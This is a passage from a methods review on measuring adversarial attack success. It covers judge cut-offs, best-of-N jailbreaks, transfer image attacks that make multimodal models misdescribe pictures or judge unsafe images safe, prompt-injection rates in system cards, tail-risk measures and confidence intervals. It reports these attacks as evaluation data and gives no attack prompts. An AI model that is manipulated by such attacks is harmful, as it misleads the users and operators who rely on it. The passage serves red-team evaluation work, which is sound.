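When scores come in steps, the success rate can depend on whether a response must score "above" the cut-off or "at least" the cut-off. The StrongREJECT formula in the first section combines two ratings from 1 to 5, so a compliant response always scores a multiple of 0.125. Five of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, including 3 and 3, give exactly 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, those responses count as successes under "at least" but not under "above".

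In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the judge's instructions assign scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to pairs of descriptions that share a general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 to pairs that share a subject but miss details, and 0.7 to 0.8 to pairs whose core meaning matches. A cut-off of 0.5 separates the same subject from a related one, and a cut-off of 0.7 requires a closer match. A description can pass either cut-off and still include parts of the original picture. In one example, the attack was meant to make a picture of a motorboat look like sheep in a field, and many models described sheep in a vehicle.

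The success rate and mean score can be used together to estimate the average score of the successful attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper's own method, O-Attack, had a success rate of 81.6% and a mean score of 0.693. The failures scored at most 0.5 each, so they contributed at most 0.092 to the mean. The successes must therefore have averaged between 0.74 and 0.85, well above the 0.5 cut-off.

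The attack with the higher success rate usually also has the higher mean. The order of MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 differs between the two measures on only three of 24 models, and on those three their success rates are at most 1.2 percentage points apart. The gap is larger on Qwen 3.5 at a budget of 12/255, where MPCAttack succeeded on 75% of images and O-Attack on 71%, but O-Attack had the higher mean (0.636 against 0.619). O-Attack must therefore have the higher success rate at some other cut-offs.

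The paper plots results for 19 models at cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. O-Attack stays ahead of FOA-Attack over most of the range, but the gap narrows at the strictest cut-offs, where many of the curves approach zero. This is good evidence that O-Attack's lead doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5, although the two attacks were already far apart at that cut-off. The choice is more likely to matter for M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, which are nearly level, and the paper has no curves for them.

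### Transfer rates on multimodal models

All these results are transfer rates. The attacker fits each perturbation to openly available models and never queries the model under test. The table gives averages at a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Success rate, 10 frontier commercial models | Mean score | Success rate, 14 other models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 0.648 | 81.7% | 0.689 |
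| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 0.583 | 69.6% | 0.625 |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 0.569 | 71.5% | 0.628 |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 0.458 | 54.0% | 0.517 |
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 0.407 | 49.1% | 0.485 |
| AnyAttack | 2.1% | 0.062 | 2.7% | 0.080 |

O-Attack's success rate on individual models ranges from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6, so the averages are poor estimates for any one model. The exact model version also matters. The model labelled "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of the lightweight Flash-Lite version, and the paper's list of model identifiers includes Grok 4.1 but not the Grok 4.3 named in the main results.

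The size of O-Attack's lead also depends on the task. On six of the commercial models, its success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than MPCAttack's. When the researchers asked the same six models questions about altered pictures, O-Attack cut their accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1% and MPCAttack cut it to 22.0%, a difference of 5.9 points. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, but an attack counts as a success only if the model describes the attacker's chosen scene.

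A third test used pictures with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content and counted a success whenever the model judged one safe. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unaltered pictures as unsafe, so by this definition the success rate was 23.7% before any attack. O-Attack raised it to 90.9%, and raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 34.3% to 99.0%.

### One score per prompt or the best of many

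The area under the ASR(τ) curve equals the mean score if each prompt has one score. Language models often give several responses to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to decide how to combine their scores.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* counts a prompt as broken if any sampled response scores above the cut-off. Only each prompt's highest score matters under this rule, so each area given earlier for this paper is the mean of those highest scores across prompts.

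The area therefore tends to grow with the number of attempts. Best-of-N had 2,000 attempts at each request and PAIR had 20, so neither the area nor the success rate compares them at equal effort. On a version of Llama 3 made more robust with latent adversarial training (LAT), PAIR broke 14% of requests and Best-of-N broke 6%, yet Best-of-N had the slightly larger area (15.2% against 14.7%). Most of Best-of-N's area comes from requests whose best response scored below 0.5, and having a hundred times as many attempts presumably helped.

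Varying the cut-off also can't show what would happen with a different judge. The paper repeats part of its comparison with a judge from the HarmBench benchmark, using the same set of requests and three robust versions of Llama 3:

| Model | Inpainting, StrongREJECT judge | Inpainting, HarmBench judge | Best-of-N, StrongREJECT judge | Best-of-N, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 98% | 82% | 6% | 3% |
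| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| MixAT | 88% | 45% | 2% | 1% |

Inpainting is ahead under both judges, but changing the judge cuts its success rate on MixAT by almost half and its lead on Circuit Breakers from 23 percentage points to 6. The ranking looks reliable here, but the success rates depend heavily on the judge.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

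probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The formula applies to one prompt, and p usually differs between prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts on each will break about 98% of them. If the attack always works on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, 392 attempts on each will break only 1%. With one attempt per prompt, the expected success rate is 1% in both cases.

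If attempts are independent and their average chance of success across prompts is p, the expected share of prompts broken within k attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The share is highest when all prompts have the same chance, because a given increase helps more when a prompt's chance is low. Raising a prompt's chance per attempt from 0 to 2% gives a 63% probability of at least one success in 49 attempts. Lowering another's from 60% to 58% makes almost no difference, since 49 attempts will almost certainly break it anyway.

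Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 13B Chat at a range of output randomness settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. Single-attempt rates alone would have hidden most of the difference between settings.

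Estimating p from the success rate over many attempts has the same problem. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* uses the formula above and treats the success rate as an estimate of the chance per attempt. Inpainting's 88% success rate on MixAT after 2,000 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.1% per attempt if all requests were equally hard. But the success rate would also be 88% if 88% of requests had a 1% chance per attempt and the rest had none, and the average chance would then be more than eight times as high.

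A judge's occasional mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts according to the same formula, and they also inflate EVUS. One precaution is to have a separate scoring model choose the most promising response to each prompt and show the judge only that one. This helps less if the scorer and the judge make the same mistakes.

### When success rates can be compared

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published success rates often can't support the comparisons researchers draw from them. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. Calling the new treatment better extends this result to patients outside the trial and assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to measure. It would also be invalid to compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival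 on the other.

A success rate is also an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, the evaluator must specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of two success rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each success rate must accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate (measurement validity). Using a larger sample does not fix a comparison that fails either requirement.

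Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a success rate of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% from one response. By the formula, a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the candidate prompts it produces as it runs.

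That would equalise the number of responses, though not necessarily the computation. If an attacker can draw 392 responses, 89% is also a fair description of the risk from Generation Exploitation, but it doesn't show that the method is better than GCG. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* compares attacks by the computation needed to reach a given success rate, but it leaves out the computation used to run the target model, which favours attacks that need thousands of responses.

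Another comparison had no equivalent of the random-noise control. Chu and colleagues (2024) gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request on Llama 2 7B Chat, they got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the apparent strength of these attacks could come from repetition, and a new attack whose success rate is measured over many attempts ought to beat simple resampling.

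Part of the problem is that researchers use the same name for different calculations. For example, an evaluator might try three attacks on four requests and find that attack A breaks request 1, attack B breaks request 2, and attack C breaks requests 1 and 3.

| What the evaluator counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of all 12 | 33% |
| Requests broken by the best single attack | 50% |
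| Requests broken by at least one attack | 75% |

Researchers have used "Top-1" for both the 50% and the 75% figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

### Doubtful prompts and unequal judges

Success rates can be poor measurements even when they are defined the same way. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something. A high rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and comparing it with another category's rate is doubtful if one set of requests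 is much easier than the other.

The judge can also be more lenient with one model than with another. Let q be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For one response per prompt,

expected success rate = t × q + f × (1 − q).

In the paper's example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge labels 76% of true successes (t) and 16% of failures (f) as successes for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. Equal judge accuracy doesn't make the measured rates comparable, because missed successes lower the rate and failures labeled as successes raise it.

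Something similar seems to have happened in a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), which Chouldechova and colleagues cite. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looks safer depends on the judge. The same problem can arise when comparing attacks on a single model, since some attacks produce more of the confused responses that judges misclassify as harmful.

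If t and f are known, the evaluator can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

q = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

For the second model, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. But estimating t and f requires trusted labels for a sample of responses from each model and each attack. The correction also magnifies small errors when t and f are close together. It also assumes that people agree on what a real success is, a difficulty Rando and colleagues raised about the word "harmful".

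Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the probability before measuring it, checking that the prompts are really requests for something harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. They exempt testing meant only to find examples of bad behaviour. They also warn that many of these problems can't be corrected later without detailed records. If an evaluator has saved 20 responses to a prompt and four are successes, a random five of them have a 72% chance of including at least one success. An evaluator who recorded only "broken within 20 attempts" couldn't calculate this.

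### Attempts in developers' system cards

Some AI developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. The figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, separates results by type of task, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without the extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. The safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

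Two other reports give comparable figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older model tested on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for 15 attempts on several companies' models. The last column below gives the formula's prediction from the one-attempt rate, assuming every test case is equally vulnerable.

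| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Every reported rate is below the equal-chance figure, as we would expect if some cases are much harder to break than others. All three results for Opus 4.5 fit a simple split in which 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance of breaking per attempt and the other 37% have none, which gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would also fit, and they could give very different rates for 1,000 attempts. Attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps trying variations of the same idea could do worse.

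The number of attempts can greatly change how safe a model looks. Schneier notes that GPT 5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1% is higher than the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. On the same test, Meta's Muse Spark had a rate of 16.5% and the least robust version of GPT 5.6 had 43.9%.

Not all developers report attack success rates for repeated attempts. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and for 1 and 200 attempts on coding and computer use. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from a test with known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A single score doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts, and a test with known attacks may understate the risk from new ones.

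Figures from the same developer aren't always comparable over time either. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new prompt-injection benchmark, so some of the apparent improvement over older system cards could come from the change of test. Running the older model on the new benchmark, with the same number of attempts, would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

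## When rare large errors matter most

In the ten-image steering example, attack A causes an error of 1° on nine images and 91° on the tenth, while attack B causes 10° on all ten. If the car can tolerate a 10° error, the 91° error may cause the only crash, but a median or trimmed mean would not reflect it. Even if only one frame in a thousand is dangerous, a camera that takes 20 frames per second would capture one about every 50 seconds.

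Codevilla and colleagues describe a similar case in two driving models that were not under attack. The models had similar prediction errors on recorded data. One made a large steering error in a turn, and in the simulator it crashed on every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trials. Codevilla and colleagues note that a brief error like this can cause a crash and is hard to detect from an average.

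### The cost each measure assumes

Each of the usual measures is an expected cost under some assumption about harm. If an error e does harm c(e), and every test input is equally likely to occur, then

expected cost = (c(e₁) + c(e₂) + … + c(eₙ)) / n.

Measuring an attack by its success rate means treating errors up to the threshold δ as harmless and all larger errors as equally harmful. Using the mean error means treating harm as proportional to the error, and using the mean squared error means treating it as proportional to the square of the error.

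| Assumed harm | Attack A | Attack B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 5°, 1 above | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| 0 up to 50°, 1 above | 0.1 | 0 | A |
| e | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| e² | 829 | 100 | A |

In a success rate with a threshold of 5°, A's 91° error counts the same as one 10° error. It counts as much as 9.1 such errors in the mean and about 83 in the mean squared error. A and B have the same mean error of 10°, and every one of B's errors equals that mean. A is therefore more harmful if harm rises more and more steeply with the size of the error, and B is more harmful if it rises more and more slowly.

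Real harm probably combines both patterns. Suppose errors up to 5° are harmless, and harm then grows in proportion to the error beyond 5° until it levels off, because there is a limit to how bad a crash can be. A does more harm than B only if harm keeps growing past 55°. If errors up to 8° are harmless instead, harm only has to keep growing past 28°.

The driving evidence doesn't favour squaring the errors. Among the better half of their models, Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of simulated trips completed had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with mean squared error, compared with 0.61 for mean absolute error and 0.64 and 0.65 for two measures that count each frame as right or wrong. They suggest that random errors from frame to frame may only make the car sway, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. However, adding up the errors over consecutive frames did not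 improve the correlation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The expected-cost formula also assumes that the attacker cannot influence which inputs occur. An attacker who can wait will choose the frame with the 91° error, so the average over all ten frames is a poor measure of the danger.

### Measures of the tail

The maximum error, 91° for A and 10° for B, is the right measure for an attacker who can pick any one of the test frames.

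A high quantile is less extreme than the maximum. The 90th percentile is the smallest error that no more than 10% of inputs exceed, so it is the threshold at which the success-rate curve falls to 10%. For A this is 1°, because only one image in ten has a larger error. Software that interpolates between neighbouring values may give 10° instead. Without interpolation, A's 90th percentile would still be 1° if the outlier were 180°.

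Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is also used in finance, does take the size of the outlier into account. It is the average of the worst share α of the errors:

CVaR = (sum of the αn largest errors) / (αn).

CVaR is the average error an attacker achieves on αn of the n inputs by choosing the most damaging ones. At α = 10%, it is 91° for A and 10° for B. At α = 20%, A's CVaR drops to 46°, and at α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean error for both.

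Papers also differ in their notation for CVaR. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) writes CVaR₀.₉ for the average over the hardest 10% of tasks, while *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses α for the share of worst cases being averaged. The first paper defines CVaR as the average of all values at or above the quantile, which can go wrong on small samples with ties. A's 90th percentile is 1° and all ten of its errors are at least 1°, so this definition would give 10° instead of 91°. Sorting the errors and averaging the largest αn avoids the problem.

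CVaR also has a simple relation to the success-rate curve. If t is the quantile,

CVaR = t + (area under the curve to the right of t) / α.

For A, the area to the right of 1° is 9°, so CVaR is 1 + 9/0.1 = 91°. This calculation uses a version of a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* to keep CVaR near a chosen limit as new data arrives, and test the method on toxic output from language models.

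The tail can also be taken over attackers or perturbations instead of inputs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* averages an agent's results over the share of attackers that harm it most, because attacks that work well against one defence often fail against another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes the worst 5% of random perturbations of each image, then averages over images. Averaging over images can still hide one on which the model fails badly under every perturbation.

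Published success rates can bound CVaR. In Zhang and colleagues' driving results for MotionTransformer, DeepBillboard and FGSM have almost the same mean steering error (1.13° and 1.10°), and UniAda's is about three times as large (3.54°). But the success rates imply that, over the 10% of frames with the largest errors to the right, the mean error is at least 24.0° for DeepBillboard, at least 23.6° for UniAda, and at most 17.0° for FGSM. DeepBillboard and FGSM therefore differ greatly in the tail despite their similar means, and UniAda's lead over DeepBillboard may not extend to the tail.

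### How many inputs the tail needs

The table shows roughly how many independent inputs an evaluator needs for the typical chance variation in a measure to be 5% of its value. The figures come from standard large-sample formulas applied to two idealised error distributions. In the thin-tailed one, the share of errors above a given level halves each time the level rises by a fixed amount. In the heavy-tailed one, that share falls to an eighth each time the level doubles.

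| Measure | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 700 | 400 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 700 | 1,700 |
| 99th percentile | 1,900 | 4,400 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 2,500 | 18,000 |

Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so driving data would need more.

If errors have no upper limit, the maximum keeps rising as the sample grows, so comparing the maximum errors of two attacks is fair only if both ran on the same inputs. A sample needs about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%, and about 3,000 for the worst 0.1%.

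### The same argument about privacy attacks

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, correctly identifying a person's record as part of that data reveals their diagnosis.

Researchers used to score membership inference attacks by accuracy, the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues reject this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on anyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first is a serious breach and the second is practically useless.

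Carlini and colleagues propose measuring the true-positive rate (the share of training-set members the attack correctly flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. This can greatly change how strong an attack appears. A simple attack that flags records where the model's prediction error is low was 60% accurate, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues also encourage researchers to publish the full curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, with logarithmic axes.

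*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a recent consensus in favour of the proposal, but later work has found several weaknesses in it.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is still an average over people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) invent a "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 records, any attack on it would have a true-positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate. In a real test on small photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack detected the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time but the average member only 4% of the time. Aerni and colleagues recommend testing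 the most vulnerable records separately, or planting records that resemble them.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random subsets of each medical dataset. For each patient, they measured how well an attack could tell the models trained on that patient's data from the rest. Overall, the attack's results were close to random guessing, but it was almost perfect on some patients. On one set of skin images, the share of patients with near-perfect attack success rose from zero with a small network to one in ten with a much larger one.

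Measuring the tail for each person requires many models, so researchers often pool everyone's scores and apply one threshold, as Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. The false-positive rate can then be far above 0.1% for some people and far below it for others, and in their tests pooling overstated the average risk. Rescaling each person's scores before pooling largely fixed this. To find the most vulnerable people, they suggest using the area under each person's curve (AUC), as Knolle and colleagues did, which requires fewer models but can miss rare leaks.

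Very low false-positive rates also leave few records to count. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% allows 25 false positives and 0.001% allows none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds varied much more between models at 0.001% than at 0.1%, and that repeated runs flagged very different records. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting results at 0.1% and 1% only if the test set is large enough. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports the area under the ROC curve at low false-positive rates, arguing that this is more stable than a single point.

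The measure also doesn't account for how rare members are. If an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, 91% of the people it flags are members when the two groups are equally large, but only 9% are when members make up 1% of the population. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require at least 95% of flagged records to be members when 10% of the population are members, and they conclude that current attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. That standard suits someone who needs proof about a named person, but as Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept, a less precise attack may still provide leads worth investigating.

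Which tail matters depends on which mistake does more harm. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate when false accusations are the main concern. For searches that must not miss members, such as copyright enforcement, it fixes a low rate of missed members and measures how many non-members the attack correctly rules out.

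Steering evaluations could set the threshold δ at the error that random noise of the same size as the attack exceeds on only 0.1% of frames. The success rate would then count only errors that such noise almost never produces.

### Checking whether an outlier is real

Tail measures use only a few values, so one false value distorts them more than it distorts the mean. With 1,000 inputs, a faulty reading of 500° adds about 0.5° to the mean error but about 50° to the average of the worst 1%. For corrupted data, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proposes splitting the sample into blocks, limiting the extreme losses in each, and taking the median of the blocks' estimates. This method could also hide a single real failure, so it is safer to inspect the largest errors individually first.

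An extreme value may be a numerical fault. The evaluator can reload the saved image and run the model on it again, alone and at higher precision. If the 91° error disappears, the cause may be the software, or the attack may depend on fractional pixel values that were lost when the image was saved. The evaluator can also check that the saved image is within the budget ε and that all angles are in the same unit. For outputs that wrap around, such as compass headings, a change from 179° to −179° is only 2°, but simple subtraction gives 358°.

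The model may also have handled the input badly before the attack. Suppose the correct angle is 0° and the attack moves the prediction from 60° to −31°. The deviation is 91°, but the error relative to the correct angle has fallen from 60° to 31°. Comparing the original prediction with the correct angle and with the predictions for neighbouring frames would reveal that the original prediction was poor. The random-noise test described earlier shows whether the model is unstable on that image.

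Finally, a later part of the system may limit the model's output. Suppose the ten images are consecutive frames, all the errors are in the same direction, and a controller lets the steering angle change by at most 5° per frame. A's 91° error, if it comes mid-sequence, shrinks to 6°, and its mean error falls from 10° to 1.5°. B's error shrinks only on the first frame, from 10° to 5°, so its mean is still 9.5°. An evaluator can check for this effect by applying the real controller's limits to the saved outputs and recalculating the errors. If the large error remains, the evaluator can replay the attack in a simulator, with the model steering, to see whether the car crashes.

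## Sampling error and what to report

An attack that succeeds on 80 of 100 test images probably won't succeed on exactly 80 of another 100. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger set, and the score as an estimate of the average over that set. The same approach suits attacks, since few people care about the particular test images. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.

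### Intervals for a success rate

The textbook interval for a success rate p measured on n inputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also found that its accuracy varies erratically. When the true rate is 0.5%, the "95%" interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 inputs but only 79.2% with 592.

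For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In the ten-image steering example, attack A succeeded on one image at a threshold of 5°, so p = 0.1 and n = 10. The formula gives (0.292 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or 1.8% to 40.4%.

| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
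|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (attack A) | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 10 of 10 (attack B) | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

The textbook interval for A includes negative rates, which are impossible, and the one for B has zero width, as if ten images were enough to determine the rate exactly. The Wilson intervals for A and B are wide but don't overlap, so if the images are a random sample, ten are enough to show that B succeeds more often at 5°.

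*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both intervals on simulated results with known true rates. The Wilson interval contained the true rate about as often as its stated confidence level, even on small samples. The textbook interval contained it less often than stated, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 inputs. The Python library SciPy can compute the Wilson interval in one line of code.

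An attack with no successes in testing needs an interval too. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no success in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 2.95%. The upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3% after 100 trials without a success, and about 3/n after n trials. The Wilson interval gives 3.7% for 100 trials because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. At 99% confidence, the one-sided limit is about 4.6/n.

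Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question here is how good the attack was, since the 3% limit applies only to the attack the evaluator ran.

### Intervals for a mean

For a mean error, many evaluators use the bootstrap. They draw n errors at random from the n saved ones, allowing repeats, and average them. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages serves as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for an ordinary mean over many inputs, where the mean ± 1.96 standard errors does the same job. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the errors divided by √n.)

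For attack A, most rounds include the 91° error between zero and three times, giving averages of 1°, 10°, 19° or 28°, and the interval runs from 1° to 28°. For attack B, every round averages 10°, so the interval has zero width.

The bootstrap can only reuse errors in the sample, which is a serious problem when a few inputs largely determine the mean. Suppose an attack causes an error of 1° on 99% of frames and 91° on the other 1%, so its true mean error is 1.9°. A random sample of 100 frames has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad ones. Every bootstrap average is then 1°, and the evaluator reports a mean of 1° with no apparent uncertainty. Over many random samples of this size, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only about 63% of the time.

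If the output has a limited range, the rule of three gives a more reliable upper limit on the mean error. For example, if a car's steering runs from −70° to 70°, no error can exceed 140°. After 100 errors of 1°, up to 3% of frames could still have larger errors, so the mean could be as high as 0.97 × 1° + 0.03 × 140°, or about 5.2°. If errors have no maximum, the sample alone can't set an upper limit on the mean.

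### A band for the whole curve

A 95% Wilson interval applies to the success rate at one threshold. Drawing one at every threshold gives a band that is too narrow for the whole curve, because the chance that at least one interval misses the true success rate is higher than 5%.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1956 how to bound the error over the whole curve at once, but left one constant unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the constant and proved that nobody can improve it. For n independent inputs, the probability that the measured curve is more than w away from the true one at any threshold is at most 2 × exp(−2nw²). Setting this to 5% gives

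w = √(ln(40) / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n.

With 100 inputs, the band is the measured curve ± 0.136, or 13.6 percentage points. Narrowing it to ± 0.05 takes about 738 inputs.

The band holds even for a threshold that someone picks after seeing the results, so it guards well against selective reporting. However, it is wider than the Wilson interval, which is only about ± 9.6 points at a success rate of 50% on 100 inputs.

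The band is just as wide in the tail, which makes it of little use there. If one input in 100 passes a high threshold, the band for the true rate runs from 0% to 14.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. An evaluator who cares mainly about rare large errors should therefore fix a high threshold in advance and report the Wilson interval there.

Reading the band horizontally at a given cumulative probability gives limits on the corresponding quantile. With 100 inputs, the true median lies roughly between the 36th and 64th percentiles of the measured errors. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the same inequality for quantiles and for CVaR, the average of the worst errors.

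### Counting independent inputs

All these formulas assume that the n inputs are independent. Neighbouring video frames are not, so 100 frames from one video contain much less information than 100 frames from 100 videos.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A language model's score on 100 problems varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

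A standard formula from survey research estimates the loss. If each group has m inputs and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

effective number of inputs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The seven simulated videos in the UniAda study have 248 frames in total, about 35 each. If the correlation between frames of the same video (ρ) were 0.5, an assumed value, those frames would give about as much information as 14 independent ones. The Wilson interval around a success rate of 50% would then be about ±23 percentage points instead of ±6.

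The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per video and treat the videos as the sample. On the driving model CILRS, UniAda's seven mean steering errors range from 18.6° to 41.9°. A t-interval for the mean across similar videos, which allows for the small number of values, runs from 21° to 37°. On MotionTransformer, the mean is 3.54° and the interval runs from 0.8° to 6.3°. Both intervals are rough, because the researchers chose the videos by hand and seven values are too few to reveal an outlier reliably.

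Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use every input and account for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The method needs enough groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were too narrow on small samples, and Qiu found that intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true value only 85% of the time when there were ten templates. When all 40 tasks in a coding test came from one software project, intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the true value, because there was no other project to draw.

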